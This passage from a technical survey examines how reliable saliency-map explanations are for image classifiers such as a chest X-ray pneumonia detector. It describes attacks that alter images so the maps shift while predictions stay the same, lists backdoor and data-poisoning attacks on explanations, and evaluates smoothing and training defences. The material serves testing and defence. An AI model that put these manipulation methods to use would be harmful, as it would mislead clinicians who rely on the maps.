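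AXE does not yet solve the problem for image networks. Rawal and colleagues tested it only on tabular data with yes-or-no outputs. In a table, "blood glucose" means the same thing in every row, but pixel 20,000 may show a rib in one patient and the heart in another, so it makes little sense to look for neighbours with a similar value at that pixel. Named concepts or anatomical regions could be used as features instead, but the score would then also depend on how well they were measured.

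A more basic limit is that a feature can predict the output without being used. If every film with a token also has inverted colours, and the network responds only to the colours, the token predicts the output equally well. AXE therefore gives the same score to an explanation that names the token and one that names the colours. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE as a way to tell apart models that perform similarly but reason differently. AXE can do this when the models' predictions on the data differ, but it uses no other information about the models. If two models agree on every film in the dataset, the same explanation gets the same score for both, even if one uses the token and the other the lung. Separating them requires an intervention, such as removing the token, and AXE was designed to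 avoid that kind of test.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns an explanation into a predictor and measures how closely that predictor reproduces the model. When this method ranked explainers for the same model and data, its rankings correlated at only 0.45 with a standard faithfulness metric and 0.43 with infidelity. Prediction-based scores can therefore supplement the deletion tests but can't replace them.

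### A minimum set of checks

A single faithfulness score is not enough to approve an explainer, because the metrics disagree so much. The four checks below are a reasonable minimum for an image network. The tester should run them on the network that will go into service and include films that the network gets wrong. The explainer's stability and its usefulness to clinicians need separate tests.

| Check | How to run it | What failure shows |
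|---|---|---|
| Scramble all the weights | Compare signed maps before and after, on images with more than one plausible object | If the map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the image or the architecture. It can't be used for finding faults in the network. |
| Delete and insert pixels | Use several fillers, including ROAD's, and report each one. Include random scores and an edge detector. | If the map never beats random scores, its ranking of pixels doesn't match what the output depends on. If the winner changes with the filler, the test hasn't shown which explainer is better. |
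| Hide a known answer | Plant a marker in real films, train a copy of the network on them and confirm that it uses the marker. Add the grid pointing game if there are several classes. | If the map misses the marker, the explainer can overlook a shortcut of that kind. A clean map is then no evidence that the real network has none. |
| Intervene on the suspected feature | Remove or change it in many films and count how often the output changes | If the output changes but the maps didn't mark the feature, they are misleading on this question. If the maps marked it and nothing changes, another feature may be enough by itself, so the tester should remove both. |

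## Measuring how far small input changes can move an explanation

An explainer can pass all four of these checks and still produce very different maps for two films that look identical to a radiologist. In a worst-case test, the tester measures how large this difference can get by searching for the small input change that moves the map most without changing the prediction.

### What may change and what must stay the same

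The outcome of the search depends on the threat model, which specifies what another party could change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Here, they can change only the input image. The usual limit is a maximum change of $\varepsilon$ to any single pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 3%.

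The tester also has to decide what counts as an unchanged prediction. Some tests require only the same label, so an X-ray whose predicted probability of pneumonia drops from 95% to 55% could still qualify. Stricter tests keep the probability of every class nearly constant. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) perturbs medical images in a direction meant to mislead the classifier, then correlates the explanation maps from before and after. Because the prediction can change in such a test, a change in the map may only reflect the change in the network's response. The study accordingly treats a low correlation as a sign of sensitivity to that perturbation, which is not in itself evidence about faithfulness.

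Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, reviewed the literature up to March 2024 and found that most published attacks assume access to the network's architecture, its weights and the explainer. People who test their own system have all three. In real use, an attacker with this access would most likely be an insider, such as a developer. Pachl and colleagues give the example of a CT scan that someone alters so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, which could lead a radiologist to take a biopsy from the wrong place. Scanner noise and file compression also change pixels slightly, but they would rarely cause the worst-case change in the explanation.

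Altering the input is only one way to corrupt an explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists ten common kinds of attack, which the table groups by what the attacker changes.

| What changes | Kinds of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Adversarial example | Same prediction, different explanation |
| A dataset | Data poisoning, either of the data behind the explanation or of the training data | A different explanation of the model as a whole |
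| Training data, then an input | Three kinds of backdoor | A hidden trigger changes the explanation, the prediction or both |
| The model | Fine-tuning to mislead; substitute models built to fool an explainer or a fairness metric | Similar predictions, different explanation or fairness score |
| The explainer | Trust manipulation | A misleading explanation that still matches the model's outputs |

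The worst-case test covers only the first row. A system that passes it may still be vulnerable to everything in the rows below, including altered models, which need separate defences. One of the backdoors changes the prediction but leaves the explanation unchanged, so a stable map would be falsely reassuring.

### A flip with two pixels

A model that returns the larger of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, can have very different gradients at nearby points. At $(1.00, 0.99)$, the output is 1.00 and depends locally only on $x_1$, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.995, 1.00)$, the output is still exactly 1.00, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Neither input has changed by more than 0.01, but all the importance has moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

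Other explainers react differently to the same step. The table uses the formulas from the first section, with zero as the reference value.

| Explainer | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.995, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.005) |
| SHAP | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

Integrated gradients flips as completely as the plain gradient, because the first pixel is the larger of the two along the whole path from zero to the first input and the smaller along the whole path from zero to the second input. SHAP's scores hardly change.

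When the input moves by 0.011, the gradient map moves by 1.41, a ratio of about 126. This ratio grows without limit as the starting point gets closer to the tie, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

Real networks contain many such ties. The maximum is a tiny ReLU network, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Sarpong and Commey note that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear, while its attribution is piecewise constant. The gradient is fixed within each region of the input space and jumps at the borders between regions, even though the prediction changes continuously there.

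### The search and how to score it

Let $\phi(x)$ be the map, $F(x)$ the vector of class probabilities, and $D$ a measure of how different two maps are. The worst-case test looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big) \;-\; \gamma\,\big\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The first term rewards a change in the explanation. The second penalises a change in the output, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how strict the penalty is. Some versions drop the penalty and instead discard any image whose label has changed. The search repeatedly computes which way to nudge each pixel to raise the total, nudges all of them a little, and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

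A ReLU network's gradient map is constant within each linear region, so tiny input changes do not affect it and the search has no direction to follow. A naive test would therefore make the explainer look perfectly stable. The standard solution is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search and then check the final image on the original network.

The result also depends on the choice of $D$. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that are still among the top $k$ after the input changes. In a map of 50,000 pixels, two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Rank correlation uses the order of all the pixels, so thousands of irrelevant background pixels can dominate it. In the two-pixel example, both measures show a total reversal for SHAP, although its scores changed by less than 0.01. SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure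 from the weight-scrambling tests, comes closer to what a viewer notices.

Overlap can also exaggerate a change when the bright pixels move only slightly. Suppose the brightest pixels in a row are at positions 1, 3 and 5 before the input changes and at 2, 4 and 6 afterwards. The top-3 overlap is zero, but the centre of the bright area has moved by only one pixel, and a radiologist would see the same smudge. Reporting the shift of the centre alongside the overlap is safer.

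### The first experiments

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) reported the first well-known test of this kind in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small CNN, classified correctly. For each photograph, they ran 300-step searches to attack the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference image. One version of the attack was designed to lower the importance of the 1,000 most important pixels, another to move the centre of the map as far as possible, and a third to concentrate importance in a chosen area. In one example of the third kind, the network still recognised a trailer truck while the maps highlighted a cloud above it.

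As a baseline, the team shifted every pixel by the same amount, up or down at random. At $\varepsilon = 8$, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three explainers. This figure overstates the visible change, because random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The searches changed the explanations far more than random noise did, without ever changing the label. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to change. Of the measures the team tried, the shift of the map's centre agreed best with what people perceived.

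Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility partly to the number of pixels. When the input moves by $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the score. Take the simplest nonlinear model, $S(x) = s(w^\top x)$, with weights $w$ and a smooth function $s$. The relative change in each pixel's importance is then

$$\frac{s''(w^\top x)}{s'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top \delta .$$

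Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and is spread evenly over the pixels, that sum is 224 for a 224 by 224 image and 32 for a 32 by 32 image. The same limit per pixel therefore has seven times the effect on the larger image, which fits the team's finding that CIFAR-10's small photographs were harder to manipulate than ImageNet's. But in this simple model every pixel's importance changes by the same factor, so the pixels keep their ranking, and the map can change shape only in a deeper network.

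In deeper networks, the input change that most disturbs the explanation can also be at right angles to the one that most disturbs the prediction. A developer who tests only whether small changes flip the diagnosis therefore learns little about how much such changes alter the explanation.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set the harder task of producing a map chosen in advance. They picked two ImageNet photographs at random, computed the map of one, and altered the other until its map looked like that of the first photograph. A photo of a dog could thus keep its label but get the explanation map of a cat photo. In the formula above, this amounts to replacing the first term with closeness to a target map.

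They did this on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six explainers: the gradient, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, another propagation method. All six produced maps that closely resembled the targets, as measured by SSIM, ordinary correlation and squared error, and the altered photographs still looked like the originals. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. For the gradient, they got comparable results on three other CNNs.

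This is stronger evidence than the earlier study provided, because the whole output vector stayed almost constant, so the map cannot have moved only because the network's confidence fell. Neither team's main experiments included Grad-CAM, although Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods these two papers showed to be manipulable. Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid might be easier or harder to move than a pixel map, so a tester should measure it separately.

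### Why the maps can turn so sharply

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their result with geometry. If images had only two pixels, all the images to which the network gives exactly the same score would form a line, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is always at right angles to this line, so moving along the line leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient exactly as much as the line bends.

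Their theorem limits this turning for networks with softplus units:

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0).$$

- $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same score, and $n$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, so the left-hand side is the change in the map.
- $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest route between them that stays on the contour. It can be much longer than the straight line.
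- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature, meaning the sharpest bend in that part of the contour. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, so the tighter the circle, the faster the gradient turns.
- $\beta$ controls how closely the softplus function, $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$, resembles a ReLU. Large values give a nearly sharp corner.
- $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

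The theorem also assumes that the gradient never shrinks to zero in the region and that the piece of contour is connected.

In the two-pixel model, the contour for an output of 1.00 has a right-angled corner at $(1, 1)$. The path along this contour between the two inputs is $0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015$ long, compared with 0.011 in a straight line. The corner has infinite curvature, so the curvature sets no limit on how far the gradient can turn along the path. If the ReLU is replaced by softplus with $\beta = 1$, the gradient changes only from $(0.502, 0.498)$ at the first input to $(0.499, 0.501)$ at the second. With $\beta = 1000$, it changes from almost exactly $(1, 0)$ to $(0.007, 0.993)$.

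The bound suggests smoothing as a remedy, but it is not a practical guarantee for a deployed network. An ordinary ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, which makes the bound infinite. $C$ comes from multiplying the sizes of the layers' weights, so in a deep network the bound is probably far larger than any change a tester would see. It also covers only the gradient, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar to hold for propagation methods because their experiments gave similar results.

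### Newer tests

Critics could dismiss these early experiments as impractical because they need the weights and hundreds of optimisation steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, designed a test with a single step and no access to the network beyond its predictions and explanations. The tester

1. finds the class that the network ranks second for the image;
2. takes another image that the network assigns to that class with high confidence;
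3. requests its explanation and selects the features with the highest positive scores;
4. blends those features faintly into the original image.

The experiments compared the method with Gaussian noise on ImageNet, using ResNet-18, a CNN, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer. They measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total. With a blending weight of 3% and the top 10% of features, the method changed the gradient map by 48.9% on ResNet-18, while noise changed it by 40.1%. On ViT-B16, the method changed it by 49.8% and noise by 23.6%.

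On the CNN, then, noise alone would produce most of the effect. With DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images, and only the top 1% of features, noise changed the explanation more than the injected features did (15.1% against 11.5%). The injected features changed the network's confidence more than noise did, though typically by only about one percentage point at this strength. The transformer result is more worrying because the injected features changed the explanation much more than noise did with both explainers. A percentage of total change can't show whether the bright region moved or the whole map changed slightly, so the test also needs a measure of location.

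In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tested CLIP, the image-and-text model from the first section. CLIP's usual heatmap shows how similar each patch of an image is to a phrase. Their method, X-Shift, alters the image until its patches resemble a phrase the tester chooses, such as "ground", while the image as a whole keeps its label, such as "bench". They describe X-Shift as needing no access to the model's parameters, but every step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which in practice requires the weights. X-Shift can still be used on CLIP because its weights are public.

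Probabilities moved by at most 0.004 across three datasets and three versions of CLIP. The team scored the heatmaps by intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both top-$k$ sets divided by the number in either. IoU fell to between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 and 0.61 on MS-COCO, and 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k. IoU gives lower scores than overlap, the share of top patches that stayed in the top set. An IoU of 0.45 means an overlap of about 62%, and 0.87 means about 93%. The shift is real on ImageNet and slight on Flickr30k, and it falls well short of the team's conclusion that explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated".

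Their check of which parts of the method matter also contains a contradiction. A lower IoU means a larger shift, but the lowest value (0.72) came from the variant with no explanation term, which they describe as barely moving the heatmap. The full method scored 0.79. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the example images are better evidence that CLIP heatmaps can move than the scores are of how far they move.

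Input changes made for one version of CLIP also moved the explanations of the other versions, but less, with IoUs of 0.59 to 0.86 compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the version they were made for. Keeping a hospital model's weights secret may therefore offer limited protection if the model is closely related to a public one.

### Is the network at fault, or the explainer?

Ghorbani and colleagues raised the objection to their own work that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the input change. On this view, the test has found a fragile network, and the explainer is not at fault. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair explainers or train better models.

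Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, take the objection further. They argue that the usual tests pick inputs that look similar to people or are numerically close, and that the network may not treat such inputs as similar at all. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 about 85%. They propose to count two images as similar only if the score of the predicted class is also close,

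$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the class score before conversion to a probability and $\delta$ is now the permitted difference in score. They then average the change in the map over many such images, which a generative network produces. To see whether the measure really separates the explainer from the network, they trained an accurate and a deliberately poor model on each of three datasets, one of them of chest X-rays.

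Controlling the output is clearly right, but it doesn't rule out the explainer or the network as the source of the instability. Dombrowski and colleagues had already held the output nearly constant, and the explanation maps still changed. In the two-pixel model, the output doesn't change at all. Kiourti and colleagues also chose a high $\delta$ in their experiments, which loosens the condition they added, and an average over generated images can hide a rare image whose explanation changes greatly.

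The two-pixel table suggests that the stability score describes a network and an explainer together, and that its interpretation depends on the question the user takes the map to answer. All four explainers describe the same function, but two of them flip while SHAP's scores barely change, so the network can't be the whole cause. The gradient is correct, because the pixel that matters for an infinitesimal change has switched. But the effect of removing a pixel hasn't switched: blanking either one lowers the output by at most 0.01 at both inputs. A radiologist who reads the map as "the network needs this region" would therefore be misled.

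The network itself also affects how much an explanation changes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that, in a single-layer model, the curvature of the score function controls how much gradient and integrated-gradients maps vary. It also finds that training a network to keep its predictions under small input changes sharpens the maps but can make them less stable by an output-based measure.

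### Running the test on one's own system

For the pneumonia detector, a developer could first limit the size of the input change. She can estimate how much pixels vary in normal use by comparing two exposures of the same test object, or one film saved at two compression settings. A limit near that level tests the explanation against accidental changes, and a larger one that is still invisible tests it against tampering. She should also decide beforehand how much the output may change, for example by requiring the same label and a probability within one percentage point of the original.

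She then computes three maps for each of a few hundred films, including some that the network gets wrong: one for the original, one after random noise at the limit, and one after the worst-case search. The search should start from several random points, because a single start can get stuck. Each altered film needs to be checked after it is saved in the hospital's normal file format, since rounding can erase the change. The report should give the median and the worst films for each measure, with the noise results next to them.

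If noise alone moves the bright region, the map is unfit for reading individual films, even if nobody tampers with them. If only the search moves it, the risk depends on who can alter images before they reach the network. If the search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, and only a mathematical guarantee can rule that out.

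## Making explanations harder to manipulate

If an explanation changes too much in the worst-case test, a developer can change how the explainer computes it or retrain the network. Changing the explainer doesn't affect the network's predictions. Retraining can address the cause, but it usually reduces accuracy, and a hospital that bought a finished network can't do it. The hospital also has to consider that the supplier may have an interest in how the explanation maps look.

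### Smoothing the map

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $N$ times and averages the gradient maps of the noisy copies:

$$\phi_{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Near a sharp bend in the function, some copies fall on each side, so the average changes gradually as the image crosses the bend.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, β-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the explainer works on a copy, $f_\beta$, in which softplus with sharpness $\beta$ replaces every ReLU:

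$$\phi_\beta(x) = \nabla f_\beta(x).$$

A small $\beta$ rounds off the corners, which reduces the curvature that lets the gradient change direction. They found a value around 1 worked well.

For a network with a single layer, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$, they proved that the two methods are essentially the same. If $g_\beta$ is the softplus version and $\epsilon$ is noise along the direction of $w$, then

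$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\big(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\big)^2}.$$

The gradient of one ReLU is either $w$ or zero. Its average over the noise is therefore $w$ times the probability that the noisy input activates the ReLU, and for this noise that probability is exactly the slope of softplus. The curve $p_\beta$ is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$, so SmoothGrad with very many noisy copies gives nearly the same map. In a deeper network, earlier layers distort the noise before it reaches the later ReLUs, so the proof no longer applies, and the only evidence is that the two kinds of map look alike.

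The two-pixel model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is one ReLU plus a linear term, so the link holds for it. Between the inputs $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.995, 1.00)$, the plain gradient jumps from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. With $\beta = 10$, the smoothed gradient moves only from about $(0.52, 0.48)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$. The change in the map divided by the change in the input falls from 126 to less than 5.

SmoothGrad gives the same two maps if it averages a great many copies, with noise that has a standard deviation of about 0.12 per pixel. Each copy contributes either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, so the random error in each entry is about 0.16 with 10 copies and 0.07 with 50. Both errors are larger than the 0.04 change in the exact average. A developer who uses SmoothGrad should run it twice on the same film and check how much the map changes.

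To test the defence, Dombrowski and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ for images they had already manipulated. The original maps reappeared for every explainer they considered, and increasing SmoothGrad's noise had the same effect. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### Is the steadier map more faithful?

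The smoothed map is the exact gradient of a network that nobody uses for predictions. At $(1.00, 0.99)$, the softplus version of the two-pixel model returns 1.064, while the real model returns 1.00. How well the softplus gradient describes the real model depends on the size of the input change. The table shows the effect of changing one pixel by 0.1.

| Change at (1.00, 0.99) | Real change in output | Gradient predicts | Smoothed map predicts |
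|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel up by 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| First pixel down by 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Second pixel up by 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Second pixel down by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The gradient is exact in two cases and off by 0.09 in two others. The smoothed map is always off, but by at most 0.05. Their average errors happen to be equal. For a change of 0.001, however, the gradient is exact, while the smoothed map assigns almost half of the attribution to a pixel that has no effect. Smoothing therefore makes the map more faithful for some questions and less faithful for others, so a reader needs to know what size of change the map describes.

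Too much smoothing is harmful whatever question the map is meant to answer. At $(1.00, 0.20)$, the second pixel does not affect the output until it rises by 0.8. With $\beta = 10$, the map correctly gives this pixel almost no weight, but with $\beta = 1$ it gives it a weight of 0.31. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the map approaches $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every input, so it is perfectly stable but contains no information about the image.

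The right $\beta$ depends on how large the numbers inside a network are, so copying the value of 1 from another network is risky. It is safer to try several values, run the worst-case test and the faithfulness checks at each, and keep the least smoothing that gives acceptable stability.

### Averaging several explainers

Another defence is to run $M$ explainers and average their maps, after scaling each so that its absolute values add up to 1:

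$$\phi_{avg}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\phi^{(m)}(x)}{\|\phi^{(m)}(x)\|_1}.$$

Baniecki and Biecek illustrate this with a photograph of a dog altered to change its guided backpropagation map. The alteration succeeds, but the mean of the maps from three other explainers changes much less. They attribute this to the attacker targeting a single method.

Averaging helps less if the explainers share a weakness. In the two-pixel model, the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion all flip, and only SHAP hardly changes. The average of the four moves from $(0.88, 0.12)$ to $(0.12, 0.88)$, so including SHAP barely helps. A developer could choose explainers that react differently to the same input change, but these usually measure different things, so their average is hard to interpret. She should also leave out any explainer that failed the weight-scrambling test. An edge detector,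 for example, would make the average steadier only by adding a part that doesn't depend on the network.

### Training losses that aim at stability

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network's predictions withstand small input changes. The developer trains on the worst version of each image within the limit, instead of the image itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

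Here, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is its classification loss. The inner search usually takes repeated small steps in whichever direction raises the loss, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). The formula has no term for the explanation, so any improvement in the maps is a by-product.

Attribution regularisation adds the map to the loss directly, with a weight $\lambda$:

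$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\big\|.$$

A curvature penalty avoids the inner search. It penalises the size of the Hessian $H$, which determines how far a small input change moves the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \|H(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \|Hv\|^2.$$

For a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, $H$ has about 2.5 billion entries. The second formula makes the penalty practical to compute because it needs only the products of $H$ with a few random vectors $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$. Like the worst-case search, this penalty needs softplus or a similar smooth function in place of ReLU.

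*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a bound that shows what training can achieve in the simplest case. For a model $s(w^\top x)$ with one layer, the gradient map satisfies

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \max_z |s''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|.$$

The first factor depends on the activation function and the second on the weights. β-smoothing reduces the first factor after training, and a training method can reduce the second by shrinking the weights. In the two-pixel model with $\beta = 10$, the bound on the ratio is 5, and the step in the example reaches 4.7. The bound is unlikely to be this tight in a deep network.

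### Feature-map smoothing

The experiments in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combine adversarial training with a small block that blurs the network's internal grids. For a stack of grids $A$, the block computes

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big),$$

where $G_\sigma$ blurs each grid separately and the learned $1 \times 1$ convolution mixes the blurred grids. The researchers placed it after the first block of layers, where it helped output-side stability most. They trained three versions of each network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. They then computed gradient and integrated-gradients maps for 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

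They measured stability in two ways. Input-side stability is the similarity between the maps before and after Gaussian noise is added to the input. Adversarial training improved it, and adding the blurring block improved it further. Output-side stability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the network's class scores, and lower values are better. The table gives this ratio for the gradient map, along with accuracy on unaltered images.

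| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, output-side ratio | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, output-side ratio | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, output-side ratio | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

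Adversarial training worsened the output-side ratio on all three datasets, and also for integrated gradients. Blurring partly reversed this, but the ratio for the gradient map stayed worse than with ordinary training, and the improvement on CIFAR-10 was negligible. The study's claim that smoothing "restores stability" is therefore too strong.

The ratio can get worse even when the maps move less. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its score by 0.10, which gives a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 12% and 0.04, the ratio rises to 3 although the map is steadier. Adversarial training is designed to reduce the change in score, which is the denominator, and this may explain much of the worse ratio. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report the changes in map and score.

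Faithfulness, measured with ROAD, stayed about the same or improved in most cases, though for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST the score fell from 0.32 to 0.28 with blurring. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also viewed gradient maps and rated their trust in the classification on a five-point scale. Their ratings were 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. They clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but people can't tell from a map's appearance whether the network used the highlighted pixels.

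The main gap is that the input-side test used only random noise. The truck and cloud experiments showed that a deliberate search can change a map much more than noise of the same size, so the test's results provide little evidence about resistance to manipulation.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, put the explanation into the training loss. Their method, EGAT, adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

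$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{egl} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{reg}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{adv})\big) + \lambda_4 \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x^{adv})\|_2$ keeps the class probabilities and the Grad-CAM map $\Phi$ close to their original values when a PGD search turns $x$ into $x^{adv}$. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
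- $\mathcal{L}_{egl}$ pulls the map towards a reference mask of where the network ought to look.
- $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ blends two images of the same class and asks for the correct label and a correspondingly blended map. It also penalises maps that highlight too much.

The experiments compared EGAT with ordinary training and six other methods, using ResNet-50 trained on eight sets of photographs, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. Under a ten-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 2% of the brightness range, EGAT had the highest accuracy on all eight sets. On the LabelMe photographs it scored 55.7%, and the next best method scored 7.3%. Its smallest lead was on one of the wildlife camera sets, 54.5% against 41.9%. On unaltered images, EGAT was more accurate than ordinary training on five sets and at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate on the other three.

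It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the explanation terms, because the main comparison doesn't include a network trained with the standard adversarial loss alone. However, Chen and colleagues report that removing any one term reduced either robustness or explanation quality.

The results for the maps themselves are mixed. Removing the highlighted regions lowered the prediction more with EGAT than with ordinary training on seven of the eight sets, which counts in EGAT's favour. Keeping only the highlighted regions also lowered it more with EGAT on seven of the eight, which counts against it. EGAT's maps seem to mark regions that the network needs but that are often not enough for the prediction. The reservations about filler pixels apply to both measures.

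The PGD search in EGAT also looks for input changes that damage the classification, whereas someone manipulating explanations looks for changes that alter the map. These can lie in quite different directions, so training may never apply the consistency term to the changes that matter most for explanations. A developer mainly concerned about manipulated maps should search during training for changes that alter the map, as the general formula for attribution regularisation does.

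EGAT's mask would be a poor choice for chest X-rays. To avoid paying people to draw masks, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image, reasoning that brightness and contrast often follow an object's outline. But the metal token is one of the brightest things on an X-ray, so the loss would reward a network whose map highlights the token and penalise one whose map highlights a dark lung. For the inverted films from Mount Sinai's emergency department, the mask would reverse light and dark.

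### Why adversarially trained networks give sparse maps

Adversarial training tends to produce maps concentrated on a few strong pixels. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, it raised a standard measure of concentration for the gradient map from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. Such maps are easier to read, but the network does not necessarily rely on better evidence.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a simpler reason for the sparsity. If each input can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the score $w^\top x$ can change by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. The maps $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have about the same length, but their sums are 1 and 1.42, so the penalty is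 smaller for the map with a single non-zero entry.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the permitted change and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. The trained networks then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a classifier that makes the smallest possible average loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

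$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha [f]_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

Here, $\mu$ is the density of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain loss functions.

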